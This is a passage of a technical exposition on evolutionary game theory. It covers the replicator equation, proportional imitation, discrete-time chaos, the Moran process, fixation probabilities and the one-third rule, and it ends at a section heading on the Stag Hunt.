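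The simpler rule of always copying a better result can spread the worse action. Suppose action A always yields 0.5, while action B yields 0.6 with probability 0.6 and nothing otherwise, or 0.36 on average. When a user of A meets a user of B, B has the better result 60% of the time, so people switch from A to B more often than back, and B spreads.

If we weight each move by the payoff difference, moves from A to B have a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and moves from B to A have a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The balance of 0.14 in favour of A equals the difference between the average payoffs.

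The same cancellation means that individuals don't need to play everyone before they compare payoffs. In *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024), each individual plays one game with a random partner, and then one individual compares its payoff with another's. Suppose a cooperator earned α and a defector β. Whichever earned less may copy the other, so the expected change in the number of cooperators is proportional to α − β, whatever its sign. Averaging over all pairs of a cooperator and a defector gives the difference between their average payoffs. In a very large population, the result is the replicator equation with its right-hand side divided by the largest possible payoff difference.

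An earlier proof assumed that individuals play many games before comparing payoffs and sometimes copy others who earn less. Fontanari's argument, which he calls elementary and non-rigorous, needs neither assumption, but it does require the copying probability to be linear in the payoff difference. Under any other rule, lucky and unlucky results do not balance out, and the replicator equation does not follow.

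### The reference simulation

In their 2008 paper on spatial structure, Roca and colleagues ran the proportional imitation rule on a complete network of 10,000 individuals. They sampled S and T in steps of 0.05, giving a grid of 41 × 41 = 1,681 games. For each game they ran 100 populations with randomly assigned strategies for 10,000 steps, a total of 168,100 runs for each map of the S-T plane. If a population had not reached full cooperation or full defection by then, they averaged its share of cooperators over the last tenth of the run.

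The maps agreed completely with the replicator equation in all four games. In their 2009 review, Roca and colleagues published the same three maps, this time calculated from theory, for starting shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. (A preprint of the 2008 paper gives the middle start as 1/5 in a caption. This is evidently a misprint, because the same paper uses that map as the reference for networks that start at 1/2.)

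The 10,000 steps are more than most of these games need, but a short run can mislead. Roca and colleagues criticise an earlier lattice study by Hauert for stopping after 48 steps, and argue that populations on lattices need well over 1,000. Even a well-mixed population may not have settled after 48 steps. In the mild Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.05 and T = 1.05, defectors earn only 0.05 more than cooperators. If half the population cooperates at the start, about 10% still does after 48 steps, and someone who stopped there might conclude that cooperation had survived.

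### The cooperation index

Roca and colleagues compare whole maps by averaging the final share of cooperators over each unit square of the S-T plane. This average, the cooperation index, can be calculated exactly for a well-mixed population.

The index is 1 for Harmony and 0 for the Prisoner's Dilemma from any mixed start. In Snowdrift, the final share of cooperators is a/(a + b), with a = S and b = T − 1, both of which run from 0 to 1 across the square. Swapping a and b gives a game with a final share of b/(a + b). The two shares add up to 1, so each pair of games averages one half and the index is 0.5.

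In the Stag Hunt, every game ends in full cooperation or full defection, so the index is the fraction of the square that ends in cooperation. Write a for −S and b for 1 − T, the losses from cooperating alone and from defecting alone. Cooperation wins if g(x0) is positive, which means

b/a > (1 − x0)/x0

From a start of one half, b has to exceed a, which is true in half of the square. From one third, b has to exceed 2a, which is true in a triangle with legs of 1/2 and 1 and an area of 1/4. From two thirds, b has to exceed only a/2, which is true in an area of 3/4.

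| Starting share of cooperators | Harmony | Stag Hunt | Snowdrift | Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |

For other initial fractions of cooperators x0, the Stag Hunt index is x0/[2(1 − x0)] when x0 is at most one half and 1 − (1 − x0)/(2x0) when x0 is larger. The index is 0.056 if 10% of the population cooperates initially and 0.944 if 90% does.

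### How much chance affects the maps

Chance could enter the simulation when individuals receive their first strategies and when they decide whether to copy. Randomness in copying hardly affects the outcome because the direction of change is never random. The fraction of cooperators ends at exactly 1 in Harmony, at exactly 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and within about one individual of the equilibrium in Snowdrift.

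The first source matters in Stag Hunts whose threshold is close to the starting share. If each of 10,000 individuals starts as a cooperator with probability one half, the number of cooperators has a standard deviation of 50, or half a percentage point. In the 21 games on the diagonal of the square, the threshold is exactly one half, so about half of the 100 runs should end in cooperation and the rest in defection. One grid step away from the diagonal, the threshold is at least 1.3 percentage points from one half, and nearly all runs of a game end the same way.

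The average over the runs on the diagonal is therefore close to 50%, although every run ends at 0 or 100%. Helbing warns in *Microscopic Foundation of Stochastic Game Dynamical Equations* that the equation for the average no longer agrees with the replicator equation when the possible outcomes fall into separate groups, as they do here.

The averages on the diagonal are uncertain by about 5 points for each game, which changes the cooperation index by less than 0.001. The way a program creates its starting populations has a larger effect. If every run began with exactly 5,000 cooperators, defectors would win all the games on the diagonal, because each defector meets one more cooperator than a cooperator does. Roca and colleagues integrated numerically with Simpson's rule, which gives the diagonal a weight of 5.5%, so the Stag Hunt index would be about 0.47 instead of 0.5.

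The corner where all four squares meet, at S = 0 and T = 1, is the only game where the simulation should clearly deviate from the theory. The replicator equation predicts no change there. In the finite population, a defector's total payoff exceeds a cooperator's by exactly the payoff from one game, so a cooperator that compares itself with a defector copies it with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. After 10,000 steps, this advantage lowers the share of cooperators from 50% to about 27%.

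### When the steps are too large

Stepwise time is harmless here because individuals respond weakly in each step. A stronger response can change the outcome completely. Replace the factor 1/M in the Snowdrift example by a free number k:

x′ = x + k x(1 − x)(0.5 − x)

where x′ is the share of cooperators after the step. If u is the deviation from one half, the deviation after the step is

u′ = u[1 − k(0.25 − u²)]

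Close to the equilibrium, each step multiplies the deviation by about 1 − k/4. For k below 4, the deviation shrinks and keeps its sign. For k between 4 and 8, it still shrinks but changes sign in every step. For k above 8, it grows, and the population swings between two shares, √(1/4 − 2/k) above and below one half. With k = 9, these shares are 1/3 and 2/3.

The table starts with 20% cooperators, except in the last column.

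| Step | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 9 | k = 16 | k = 16, starting at 0.201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.201 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.14 |

The last two columns show chaos. The rule is deterministic, yet two starting shares that differ by a tenth of a percentage point lead to 92% and 14% cooperators after six steps. For k = 16, this happens because each step multiplies the angle θ by −3 if the share is written as x = (1 + sin θ)/2, so a small difference between two angles triples every time. Above k = 16, the formula can produce shares below 0 or above 1.

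In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2024) prove these results for games with any mixed equilibrium p. Proportional imitation settles at p as long as k is at most 2/[p(1 − p)], which is 8 when p is one half. If p is below 1/3 or above 2/3, it settles there for every k that keeps the shares between 0 and 1. If p is close to one half, a large enough k leads to chaos.

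They compare proportional imitation with two other models that also become the replicator equation as the steps shrink to zero. In the first, generations are separate and each type multiplies by 1 + δπ, where π is its payoff and δ is the length of a generation. This population converges to the mixture for every δ, because the model divides the new shares by the average growth factor, which also increases with δ. In the second, a learning algorithm called exponential weights, large steps lead to chaos for every p except one half, where the population ends up alternating between two shares.

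A very large k requires individuals to respond several times to the same outdated payoffs. If each individual looks at only one other per step, k can't exceed 2 in the example, because the payoff difference can be as large as 0.5 and a probability can't exceed 1. The deviation then shrinks by at most half in each step and never changes sign. The same limit applies to every Snowdrift game, so the proportional imitation rule, with its normaliser, never overshoots in a large well-mixed population.

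Without the normaliser, the size of the payoffs matters in discrete time. Multiplying all payoffs by 9 only speeds up the replicator equation. In a discrete-time equation that adds x(1 − x) times the payoff difference at each step, it raises k from 1 to 9, and a population that would have settled at one half instead cycles between one third and two thirds.

Vilone, Robledo and Sánchez (2011), in *Chaos and unpredictability in evolutionary dynamics in discrete time*, studied this stepwise equation for a wide range of S and T, with R = 1 and P = 0. They found cycles and chaos, but only fixed shares within the four unit squares. The condition for a stable mixture explains why. It is

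S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1) < 2

which can fail only if S is above 2 and T is above 3. In such a game, a cooperator and a defector each earn more than twice as much as two cooperators would. Along the line S = T, the mixture becomes unstable at about 4.56.

In Snowdrift-type games the chaotic shares stay between 0 and 1, so a real population could follow them. In the Harmony region with large payoffs they leave this range, and Vilone and colleagues assume that the population then stays at the boundary it crossed. Which boundary it reaches, and when, can depend so sensitively on the starting share that neither is predictable in practice. This kind of chaos requires discrete time, because a continuous-time system needs at least three dimensions to be chaotic and a two-strategy game has only one. According to *A Half-Century Research Footpath in Statistical Physics* (2024), the researchers turned to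 discrete time for this reason. They suggest that experiments with human volunteers, using suitable payoffs and separate rounds, could test the effect.

### Other rules for changing strategy

Many studies of networks use a different rule for changing strategy. Roca and colleagues describe five alternatives to proportional imitation:

- Under the multiple replicator rule, an individual checks all its neighbours at once, each with the probability from the proportional imitation rule, so it is more likely to switch.
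- Under the Moran-like rule, it adopts the strategy of a neighbour, or keeps its own, with probabilities proportional to payoff. (A constant added to all payoffs prevents negative values.)
- Under the Fermi rule, it looks at one neighbour and copies it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the neighbour's payoff minus its own and β sets the strength of selection. It sometimes copies a neighbour who earned less.
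- Under unconditional imitation, it copies the neighbour with the highest payoff if that neighbour earned more than it did.
- Under best response, it switches with a fixed probability to the strategy that would earn most against its current neighbours, even if none of them plays it.

Roca and colleagues say that on a complete network the choice of rule generally does not change the outcome. This is true of Harmony, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, except when the population starts very close to the threshold or selection is extremely weak. All of these rules favour the strategy with the higher payoff, and in these games a large step only brings the population closer to its final state.

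In Snowdrift, overshooting the equilibrium can change where the population ends up. Suppose that S = 0.5, T = 1.5, 20% of players cooperate, and everyone updates at the same time by unconditional imitation. Cooperators earn more than defectors, so all defectors switch at once. The population then stays fully cooperative because there are no defectors left to copy. A mixed population that starts with more than 50% cooperators ends in full defection instead.

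The multiple replicator rule gives practically the same result, because each defector checks 2,000 cooperators and has a 20% chance of copying each one. The chance that it copies none of them is 0.8 to the power of 2,000.

The cooperation index can hide this failure. Under unconditional imitation starting from one half cooperators, Snowdrift games end in full cooperation if x_e is above one half and in full defection if it is below. Each outcome covers half of the square, so the index is 0.5, as in the reference, although hardly any game has the right outcome. The error becomes visible from other starting fractions, since the index is 0.75 from one third and 0.25 from two thirds.

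Under the other rules, the population stays closer to the mixture. The expected change per step under the Moran-like rule is again x(1 − x)g(x), divided by the population's average payoff (plus the constant, if there is one). The population fluctuates around x_e because individuals draw their new strategies at random. With 10,000 individuals in the example, the fluctuations have a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points.

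Under the Fermi rule, the expected change is x(1 − x) tanh(βd/2), where d is now a cooperator's payoff minus a defector's. This change has the same sign as g(x), so the rest points are the same. But if individuals compare their total payoffs, even a small advantage per game adds up to a large d over 9,999 games, and nearly everyone who looks at an individual with a higher payoff copies it. In the example, the mixture is unstable if β is above about 0.0016, and for much larger values the population swings between roughly 25% and 75% cooperators.

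Roca and colleagues use best response with a switching probability of 0.1. Under this rule, the share of cooperators keeps moving within a band ten percentage points wide that contains x_e.

All of these problems come from individuals changing strategy at the same time. If they change one at a time and payoffs adjust after each change, the population can overshoot x_e by only one individual before the advantage reverses. All six rules then lead to x_e, exactly or with small fluctuations.

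Changing the payoff scale also affects the rules differently, which matters for the convention that R = 1 and P = 0. The table shows the outcome of Snowdrift with simultaneous updating, then the effect of changing all payoffs in the same way.

| Rule | Final state in Snowdrift | Adding a constant | Multiplying by a positive number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | x_e | No effect | No effect |
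| Multiple replicator | One extreme or the other | No effect | No effect |
| Moran-like | Close to x_e | Changes the strength of selection | No effect |
| Fermi | Close to x_e, or cycles if β is large | No effect | Changes the strength of selection |
| Unconditional imitation | One extreme or the other | No effect | No effect |
| Best response | Within a band around x_e | No effect | No effect |

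The entries in the last two columns hold only if everyone has the same number of neighbours, as on a complete network. Luthi, Tomassini and Pestelacci (2009), in *Evolutionary Games on Networks and Payoff Invariance Under Replicator Dynamics*, show how proportional imitation changes when the number of neighbours varies. Adding 1 to every payoff gives an individual with 100 neighbours an extra 100 and an individual with two neighbours an extra 2, so the well-connected individual becomes more likely to be imitated whichever strategy it plays. On such a network, converting a game to R = 1 and P = 0 can change its outcome unless individuals compare average payoffs per game instead of total payoffs.

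## The Moran process: how chance changes the predictions in a finite population

Under proportional imitation on a complete network, chance hardly affects where the population ends up. Chance matters more in biological reproduction, because a fit individual may die before it breeds and an unfit one may breed by luck. The Moran process, named after the statistician Patrick Moran, models this randomness in a population of constant size. Researchers first applied it to games in the early 2000s.

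### One birth and one death at a time

Suppose that n of N individuals cooperate. An individual with an average payoff of π per game has the fitness 1 − w + wπ, where w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the game matters. At w = 0 everyone is equally fit, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. Each step then has two parts:

1. One individual reproduces. The chance that it is a particular individual is proportional to that individual's fitness.
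2. The offspring replaces one individual drawn at random, with equal chances for all.

The number of cooperators rises by one if a cooperator reproduces and a defector dies, and falls by one in the opposite case. With f_C and f_D for the fitness of each type, the two probabilities are

T⁺ = [n f_C/(n f_C + (N − n) f_D)] × (N − n)/N

T⁻ = [(N − n) f_D/(n f_C + (N − n) f_D)] × n/N

In one Stag Hunt, two cooperators earn 1 each, a cooperator earns 0.01 against a defector, the defector earns 0.8, and two defectors earn 0.2 each. With five cooperators among ten individuals and selection intensity w = 1, a cooperator averages 0.45 and a defector 0.53. In the next step, the number of cooperators rises by one with probability 22.9%, falls by one with probability 27.1%, and otherwise stays the same. Selection favours defectors, but because reproduction and death are random, cooperators are only slightly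 less likely to increase than to decrease.

Without mutation, every finite population eventually becomes uniform. From any mixture there is some chance, however small, that the next steps all go the same way until one type is gone. The population has unlimited opportunities for such a run, and a lost type never comes back. Hauert explains the same result by noting that everyone alive eventually descends from a single member of the original population. If the two types are equally fit, each of the N original members is equally likely to be that ancestor, so a single mutant takes over with probability 1/N, which is the neutral benchmark.

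### The probability of taking over

Let φ_n be the probability that n cooperators eventually take over, which is called their fixation probability. It must equal the average of the fixation probabilities one step later:

φ_n = T⁺φ_(n+1) + T⁻φ_(n−1) + (1 − T⁺ − T⁻)φ_n

Write γ_n for the ratio T⁻/T⁺, which simplifies to f_D/f_C. The equation then becomes

φ_(n+1) − φ_n = γ_n(φ_n − φ_(n−1))

Each additional cooperator therefore raises the fixation probability by γ_n times as much as the one before. Since φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1, all the increases add up to 1, which gives the result for a single cooperator:

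φ_1 = 1/(1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1))

For n cooperators, the numerator is the sum of the first n terms of the denominator.

If a mutant is always r times as fit as the others, every γ is 1/r and the formula reduces to (1 − 1/r)/(1 − 1/r^N). In a population of 100, a mutant with a 10% advantage takes over about 9% of the time, a neutral mutant 1% of the time, and a mutant that is less fit by the same factor (r = 1/1.1) about 7 times in a million.

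### From random steps to the replicator equation

Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert (2005), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics*, worked out which equation a process of this kind approaches as the population grows. They measured time in units of N steps, roughly one generation. The share of cooperators then changes at the average rate T⁺ − T⁻, plus random noise with a strength of

√[(T⁺ + T⁻)/N]

The noise shrinks as one over the square root of N and disappears in an infinite population. For the Moran process, what remains is

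dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x)/[(1 − w)/w + average payoff]

This is the adjusted replicator equation, which Maynard Smith had proposed as an alternative to the standard one. The standard equation comes from a different rule, in which a random individual compares its payoff with that of another and switches with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × (the other's payoff − its own)/(largest possible difference)

Under the pairwise comparison rule, an individual can switch to a strategy that earns less, which cannot happen under proportional imitation. The rule compares only two individuals, while the Moran process depends on the fitness of the whole population.

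The two equations have the same rest points, because the extra divisor is positive and changes only the speed. In Traulsen and colleagues' main example, a Prisoner's Dilemma with w = 0.9 that starts with 10% defectors, defectors spread about 1.6 times as fast under the Moran process at first and 2.7 times as fast near the end, because the divisor shrinks as the average payoff falls. With two interacting populations, each has its own divisor, and the outcome can also change. Traulsen and colleagues show this for a cyclic game between males and females, in which the mixture is unstable under the Moran process below a critical population size.

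In a donation game with S = −0.5 and T = 1.5, under the pairwise rule with w = 1, selection lowers the share of cooperators from one half by about 6 percentage points in the first generation, whatever the population size. The random change in that share has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points with 100 individuals and 0.5 with 10,000. These figures cover only one generation. Noise never quite vanishes in a finite population, and over a long enough period it can determine the outcome.

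### Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma: almost certain

In games where one strategy is always better, chance rarely changes the winner unless the population is small or the better strategy starts out very rare. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* gives an exact formula for the donation game under the Fermi rule, applied to one individual at a time. If d is the payoff advantage of defectors, then n cooperators take over with probability

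φ_n = (e^(wdn) − 1)/(e^(wdN) − 1)

With S = −0.5, T = 1.5 and w = 0.1, a population that starts half cooperative ends in full cooperation 42% of the time if it has 10 members, 7% of the time if it has 100, and about once in 78 billion runs if it has 1,000. The replicator equation predicts that full cooperation never happens in any of the three cases.

A single defector among 99 cooperators takes over 5% of the time, which is five times the neutral probability. Otherwise, its lineage dies out. The replicator equation predicts that defectors win from any mixed start, so it poorly predicts the fate of a single mutant even when it correctly predicts what happens to a large group.

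Very small populations can also reverse the direction of selection, because nobody plays against themselves. In the Harmony game with S = 0.25 and T = 0.75, a single cooperator in a population of three averages 0.25, while each defector averages 0.375. In a population of four they earn the same, and in larger populations the cooperator earns more.

### Stag Hunt: the threshold becomes a slope

Roca and colleagues give the example of a Stag Hunt with payoffs 1, 0.01, 0.8 and 0.2. Under the replicator equation, cooperators take over if they start above 49% of the population and die out if they start below it. The table gives the probability that cooperators take over under the Moran process with w = 1.

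| Starting share of cooperators | 10 individuals | 100 individuals | 1,000 individuals | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 16% | 13% | 0.4% | 0 |
| 50% | 28% | 43% | 60% | 100% |
| 60% | 42% | 75% | 99.8% | 100% |

The threshold is visibly sharp only in a large population, and it is higher in a small one. In the group of ten, cooperators earn more than defectors only if there are at least seven cooperators.

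The population reaches its final state quickly. *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* (2008) finds that a mutant that takes over in a game like this takes a number of steps that grows as N ln N, or about ln N generations. Antal and Scheuring's *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* shows that, in any given game, both strategies take the same average time to take over when they succeed, even if one of them rarely does.

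### Snowdrift: a mixture that lasts, then disappears

Roca and colleagues' Snowdrift example has payoffs of 1, 0.2, 1.8 and 0.01, which put the stable mixture at 19% cooperators. Under the Moran process, the population still ends in full defection unless it starts very close to full cooperation.

The important difference is how long the population takes to become uniform. With 100 individuals and w = 1, a population that starts half cooperative takes about 3.2 million steps on average, or 32,000 generations. Until then, it fluctuates around the mixture, with between 9 and 29 cooperators about 93% of the time. Adding ten individuals roughly triples the average time to uniformity, so a population of 200 takes several billion generations. The time also varies widely from run to run.

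Defectors win in the end because 19% cooperators is much closer to 0 than to 100%. A run of chance events that eliminates the 19 cooperators is improbable, but one that eliminates the 81 defectors is far less probable, because selection against cooperators grows stronger as they spread.

In a group of ten, the same payoffs that produce coexistence in a large population make defection the better strategy, however many cooperators there are. A single cooperator earns 0.2 while the nine defectors average 0.209, and the gap widens as the number of cooperators increases.

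### The one-third rule

In a Stag Hunt, a single cooperator among defectors earns less than they do, and the replicator equation predicts that its strategy disappears. Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues (2004), in *Emergence of Cooperation and Evolutionary Stability in Finite Populations*, found that in a finite population of size N, the cooperator can still have a better chance of taking over than a neutral mutant, whose chance is 1/N. This happens if selection is weak, N is large, and the threshold x_e is below one third.

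The fixation formula shows why. When w is small, each γ_i is approximately 1 − w g_i, where g_i is the payoff advantage of cooperators when there are i of them. Multiplying out the products gives

φ_1 ≈ 1/[N − w Σ (N − i) g_i]

with the sum running from i = 1 to N − 1. The advantage at one cooperator counts N − 1 times, because it appears in every product, while the advantage at N − 1 cooperators counts once. The weights fall steadily from the start of the invasion to its end, and the average share of cooperators under these weights is one third. Since g is a straight line, its weighted average is simply its value there, so the sum is positive if

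g(1/3) > 0

In a Stag Hunt, this means x_e < 1/3. The rule therefore amounts to asking who earns more when a third of the population cooperates. In Snowdrift the same inequality means x_e > 1/3. (*Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* puts the limit for Snowdrift at two thirds in words, but this does not follow from the inequality it derives.)

Nowak and colleagues applied the rule to tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at first and then copies its partner's previous move. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 and an average of ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 30 each and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. The threshold is 1/17, or about 6%. In a population of 100 with w = 0.001, a single tit-for-tat player takes over with a probability of about 1.2%, compared with 1%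 for a neutral mutant. Selection can therefore favour tit-for-tat even when it starts with a single player, although the strategy still dies out in nearly 99% of cases.

The exact condition for weak selection depends on population size. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat meets it only if the game lasts more than 10.5 rounds on average in a population of three, 6.75 in a population of four, and three in a very large one. In very small populations, helping a competitor puts the helper at too great a disadvantage.

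Weak selection means that Nw is small, which is a stricter condition than a small w. The table gives the fixation probability of a single cooperator, as a multiple of 1/N, in two Stag Hunts with large N and small w. One has S = −0.25 and T = 0.25, and the other has S = −0.4 and T = 0.4.

| Nw | Threshold of 25% | Threshold of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 1.19 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
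| 100 | 0.18 | 0.001 |

The one-third rule correctly separates the two games when Nw is 1. At Nw = 100, cooperators in both games do worse than neutral mutants, as the replicator equation suggests. For any fixed strength of selection, the chance of invading a strategy that is stable in the infinite population falls to zero as the population grows. An intermediate population size is therefore best for a new cooperative strategy.

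Within its limits, the rule also holds for the Wright-Fisher process, in which whole generations are replaced at once, and for a very broad class of models in population genetics, according to *Universality of weak selection* (2010). It can fail in a growing population, where simulations in *Effects of population growth on the success of invading mutants* (2016) show that stronger selection can help a mutant even when the threshold is one third or more. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (2014) notes that in games with more than two players, the condition no longer depends directly on the position of the equilibrium.

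Nowak and colleagues also used fixation to define evolutionary stability in a finite population. A strategy is stable there if a single mutant earns less than the residents and has a fixation probability below 1/N. In one of their examples, both strategies are evolutionarily stable in the usual sense, but under the finite-population definition only the first is stable in populations of up to 12, both are stable from 13 to 52, and only the second is stable from 53 upwards. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues count eight possible patterns of selection between two strategies in finite populations, compared with three in infinite ones.

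### When the final state disagrees with the equation

We can also use fixation probabilities to test the replicator equation as a whole. Chalub and Souza (2026), in *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, call the Moran process and the equation compatible if their long-run predictions match as the population grows. This requires the probability that cooperators take over to approach 0 where the equation leads to full defection, 1 where it leads to full cooperation, and some value strictly between 0 and 1 where it leads to a mixture.

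Their main tool is the fitness potential, a curve whose slope is the payoff advantage of cooperators with its sign reversed:

V(x) = −∫₀ˣ g(s) ds

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = −x(1 − x)V′(x), so the population always moves downhill on this curve. For large populations and weak selection, the probability that cooperators take over from a starting share x is approximately

φ(x) = ∫₀ˣ e^(NwV(s)) ds / ∫₀¹ e^(NwV(s)) ds

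Chalub and Souza let w shrink as the population grows, but more slowly than 1/N, so that Nw still goes to infinity. The exponential then grows so steeply that only the highest point of V matters. If w shrinks exactly as 1/N, selection and chance stay in balance and the limit is a different equation, the Kimura equation.

In Harmony the curve slopes down from x = 0 to x = 1, and cooperators take over from almost any start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the curve is highest at x = 1, and cooperators almost never take over. In the Stag Hunt the curve peaks at x_e, where the probability that cooperators take over jumps from 0 to 1. All three results are consistent with the replicator equation.

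In Snowdrift the curve is lowest at x_e and peaks at both ends, with height 0 on the left and (T − 1 − S)/2 on the right. From every mixed start, the probability that cooperators take over approaches 0 if the right peak is higher (x_e < 1/2), 1 if the left peak is higher (x_e > 1/2), and 1/2 if the peaks are equally high (x_e = 1/2). Snowdrift games are therefore compatible with the replicator equation only when x_e = 1/2.

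This result is consistent with the long-lived mixture in Roca and colleagues' example, because compatibility depends on which strategy is left after the mixture breaks down, however long that takes. A Snowdrift game with S = 0.49 and T = 1.51, whose mixture is 49% cooperators, shows both effects. The population starts at the mixture, and the last column gives the exponential factor e^(0.12Nw) in the average wait for the mixture to break down.

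| Nw | Probability that cooperators eventually take over | Exponential factor in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 3 |
| 100 | 28% | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10⁵² |

When the population is large enough that defectors are almost certain to win eventually, their victory takes too long for anyone to observe. The replicator equation then describes the mixture an observer would find at nearly any moment, though it is wrong about the final state, which lies far in the future. In a small population, or with very weak selection, one strategy may take over soon enough for this error to matter.

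The exception at one half is also fragile, because the slightest change in payoffs makes one peak higher. When Chalub and Souza applied the exact fixation formula to a perfectly symmetric game, computer rounding errors were enough to push a probability that should have been one half towards zero. They also show that a Moran process can be compatible with a mixture other than one half if more than two individuals play each game. Three players are enough for a mixture between one third and two thirds, and the number needed grows without limit as the mixture approaches zero or one.

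Chalub and Souza suggest that their result may help to explain Lewontin's paradox, the observation that large populations have much less genetic diversity than neutral theory predicts. They conclude that lasting mixtures should be rare except perhaps in populations of intermediate size. This inference is doubtful for two-player Snowdrift games, because the wait until one strategy is lost grows exponentially with Nw, so larger populations keep both strategies for longer. The wait depends on the height of the lower peak above the bottom of the valley, which is S x_e/2 if x_e is below one half and is above zero for every Snowdrift game. The wait is shorter when x_e is near 0 or 1, and in Chalub and Souza's own calculations for 100 individuals, mixtures near one half last longest.

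## When few games are played between generations

The replicator equation and the Moran process as described so far both give every individual the average payoff of its strategy. Actual payoffs come close to that average only if individuals play many games before the next birth and death. If they play few, some meet only cooperators, some only defectors, and many do not play at all.

### A model with s games per replacement

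In 2006, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics*, made the number of games a parameter, s. Their model repeats a cycle of three steps:

1. Two individuals drawn at random from the population of N play the game. This happens s times, with a new draw each time.
2. One individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to the payoff it has collected, and its offspring replaces an individual drawn at random.
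3. All payoffs return to zero.

Payoffs can't be negative here, because they determine probabilities. A generation is N replacements, so an individual plays about 2s games in its lifetime, but only the games since the last replacement affect who reproduces.

If s is very large, the pairs that play reflect the population closely. A share x² of them consists of two cooperators, 2x(1 − x) are mixed, and (1 − x)² consist of two defectors. All cooperators together then earn an amount proportional to x f_C, and all defectors an amount proportional to (1 − x) f_D. The probability that a cooperator reproduces is

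x f_C/[x f_C + (1 − x) f_D]

This is the ordinary Moran process, with the same rest points as the replicator equation.

### One game per replacement

With s = 1, only the two individuals who have just played can reproduce.

| Pair that plays | Probability | Chance that a cooperator reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | x² | 1 |
| One of each | 2x(1 − x) | S/(S + T) |
| Two defectors | (1 − x)² | 0 |

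R and P have dropped out. Two cooperators may earn far more than two defectors, but they compete only with each other, and one of them reproduces whatever they earned. Multiplying the columns, adding up, and subtracting x for the chance that a cooperator dies gives the expected change in the number of cooperators:

x(1 − x)(S − T)/(S + T)

When few games are played between generations, the dynamics look like the replicator equation with a constant payoff advantage, so one strategy takes over in every type of game. Cooperators spread if S > T, and defectors spread if T > S.

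Within the four unit squares of the S-T plane, S exceeds T only in half of the Harmony square. Adding a constant to all payoffs to avoid negative numbers does not change this. In a large population that starts half cooperative, the cooperation index is therefore 0.5 for Harmony and 0 for the other three games. These values are below the reference values for every game except the Prisoner's Dilemma.

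Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, in *The importance of selection rate in the evolution of cooperation*, explain the effect with a Stag Hunt whose payoffs are R = 6, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 2. If half the population cooperates and many pairs play between generations, cooperators and defectors earn the same total, so neither has an advantage. If only one pair plays, a defector paired with a cooperator has a five in six chance of reproducing. Averaged over all possible pairs, the chance that a cooperator reproduces is only one third.

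Roca and colleagues found that, in all 12 classes of symmetric 2×2 games, fast selection (small s) favours the strategy that earns more when the two strategies meet. In a social dilemma, that strategy is defection. Defection still wins the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperators need an even larger starting share to have any chance of taking over.

### Harmony: defectors win, then lose

The 2009 review by Roca and colleagues gives the example of a Harmony game with R = 1, S = 0.25, T = 0.75 and P = 0.01. Here (S − T)/(S + T) is −0.5, so with one game per replacement, cooperators decline on average as fast per generation as they do in the donation game with S = −0.5 and T = 1.5.

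When nearly everyone cooperates, the number of defectors is 1.5 times as likely to rise as to fall in the next step. The chance that m initial defectors all die out is therefore about (2/3)^m, which is 67% for one defector, 13% for five and 1.7% for ten. If 50 of 100 individuals defect at the start, cooperators take over about once in ten billion runs.

A short calculation shows how many games it takes to reverse this result. Suppose there is one defector in a very large population of cooperators. It plays in one of the s games with probability 2s/N. It then earns T, its partner earns S, and each of the other s − 1 pairs earns 2. The defector reproduces with probability

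(2s/N) × T/[S + T + 2(s − 1)]

and dies with probability 1/N. Its death is more likely than its reproduction if

s > ½[1 + (1 − S)/(1 − T)]

The population size cancels out. By the same reasoning, with P close to zero, a single cooperator among defectors is more likely to reproduce than to die if s > ½(1 + T/S). In the example, both limits are 2, apart from a tiny correction for P.

With one game per replacement, defectors win. With two, defectors keep a slight advantage, and cooperators take over about 28% of the time in a population of 100 that starts half cooperative. With three, cooperators almost always take over. This agrees with exact calculations by Roca and colleagues, who found that the outcome changes at two or three games per replacement in populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. By about 10 games, the result is nearly the same as with unlimited games.

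The limit depends heavily on the payoffs and grows without bound as T approaches 1. In a Harmony game with S = 0.01 and T = 0.99, a few defectors can spread among cooperators unless there are more than 50 games per replacement. Roca and colleagues note that, for some payoffs, defectors can win Harmony games even when s is comparable to the population size.

### Stag Hunt: the threshold moves towards full cooperation

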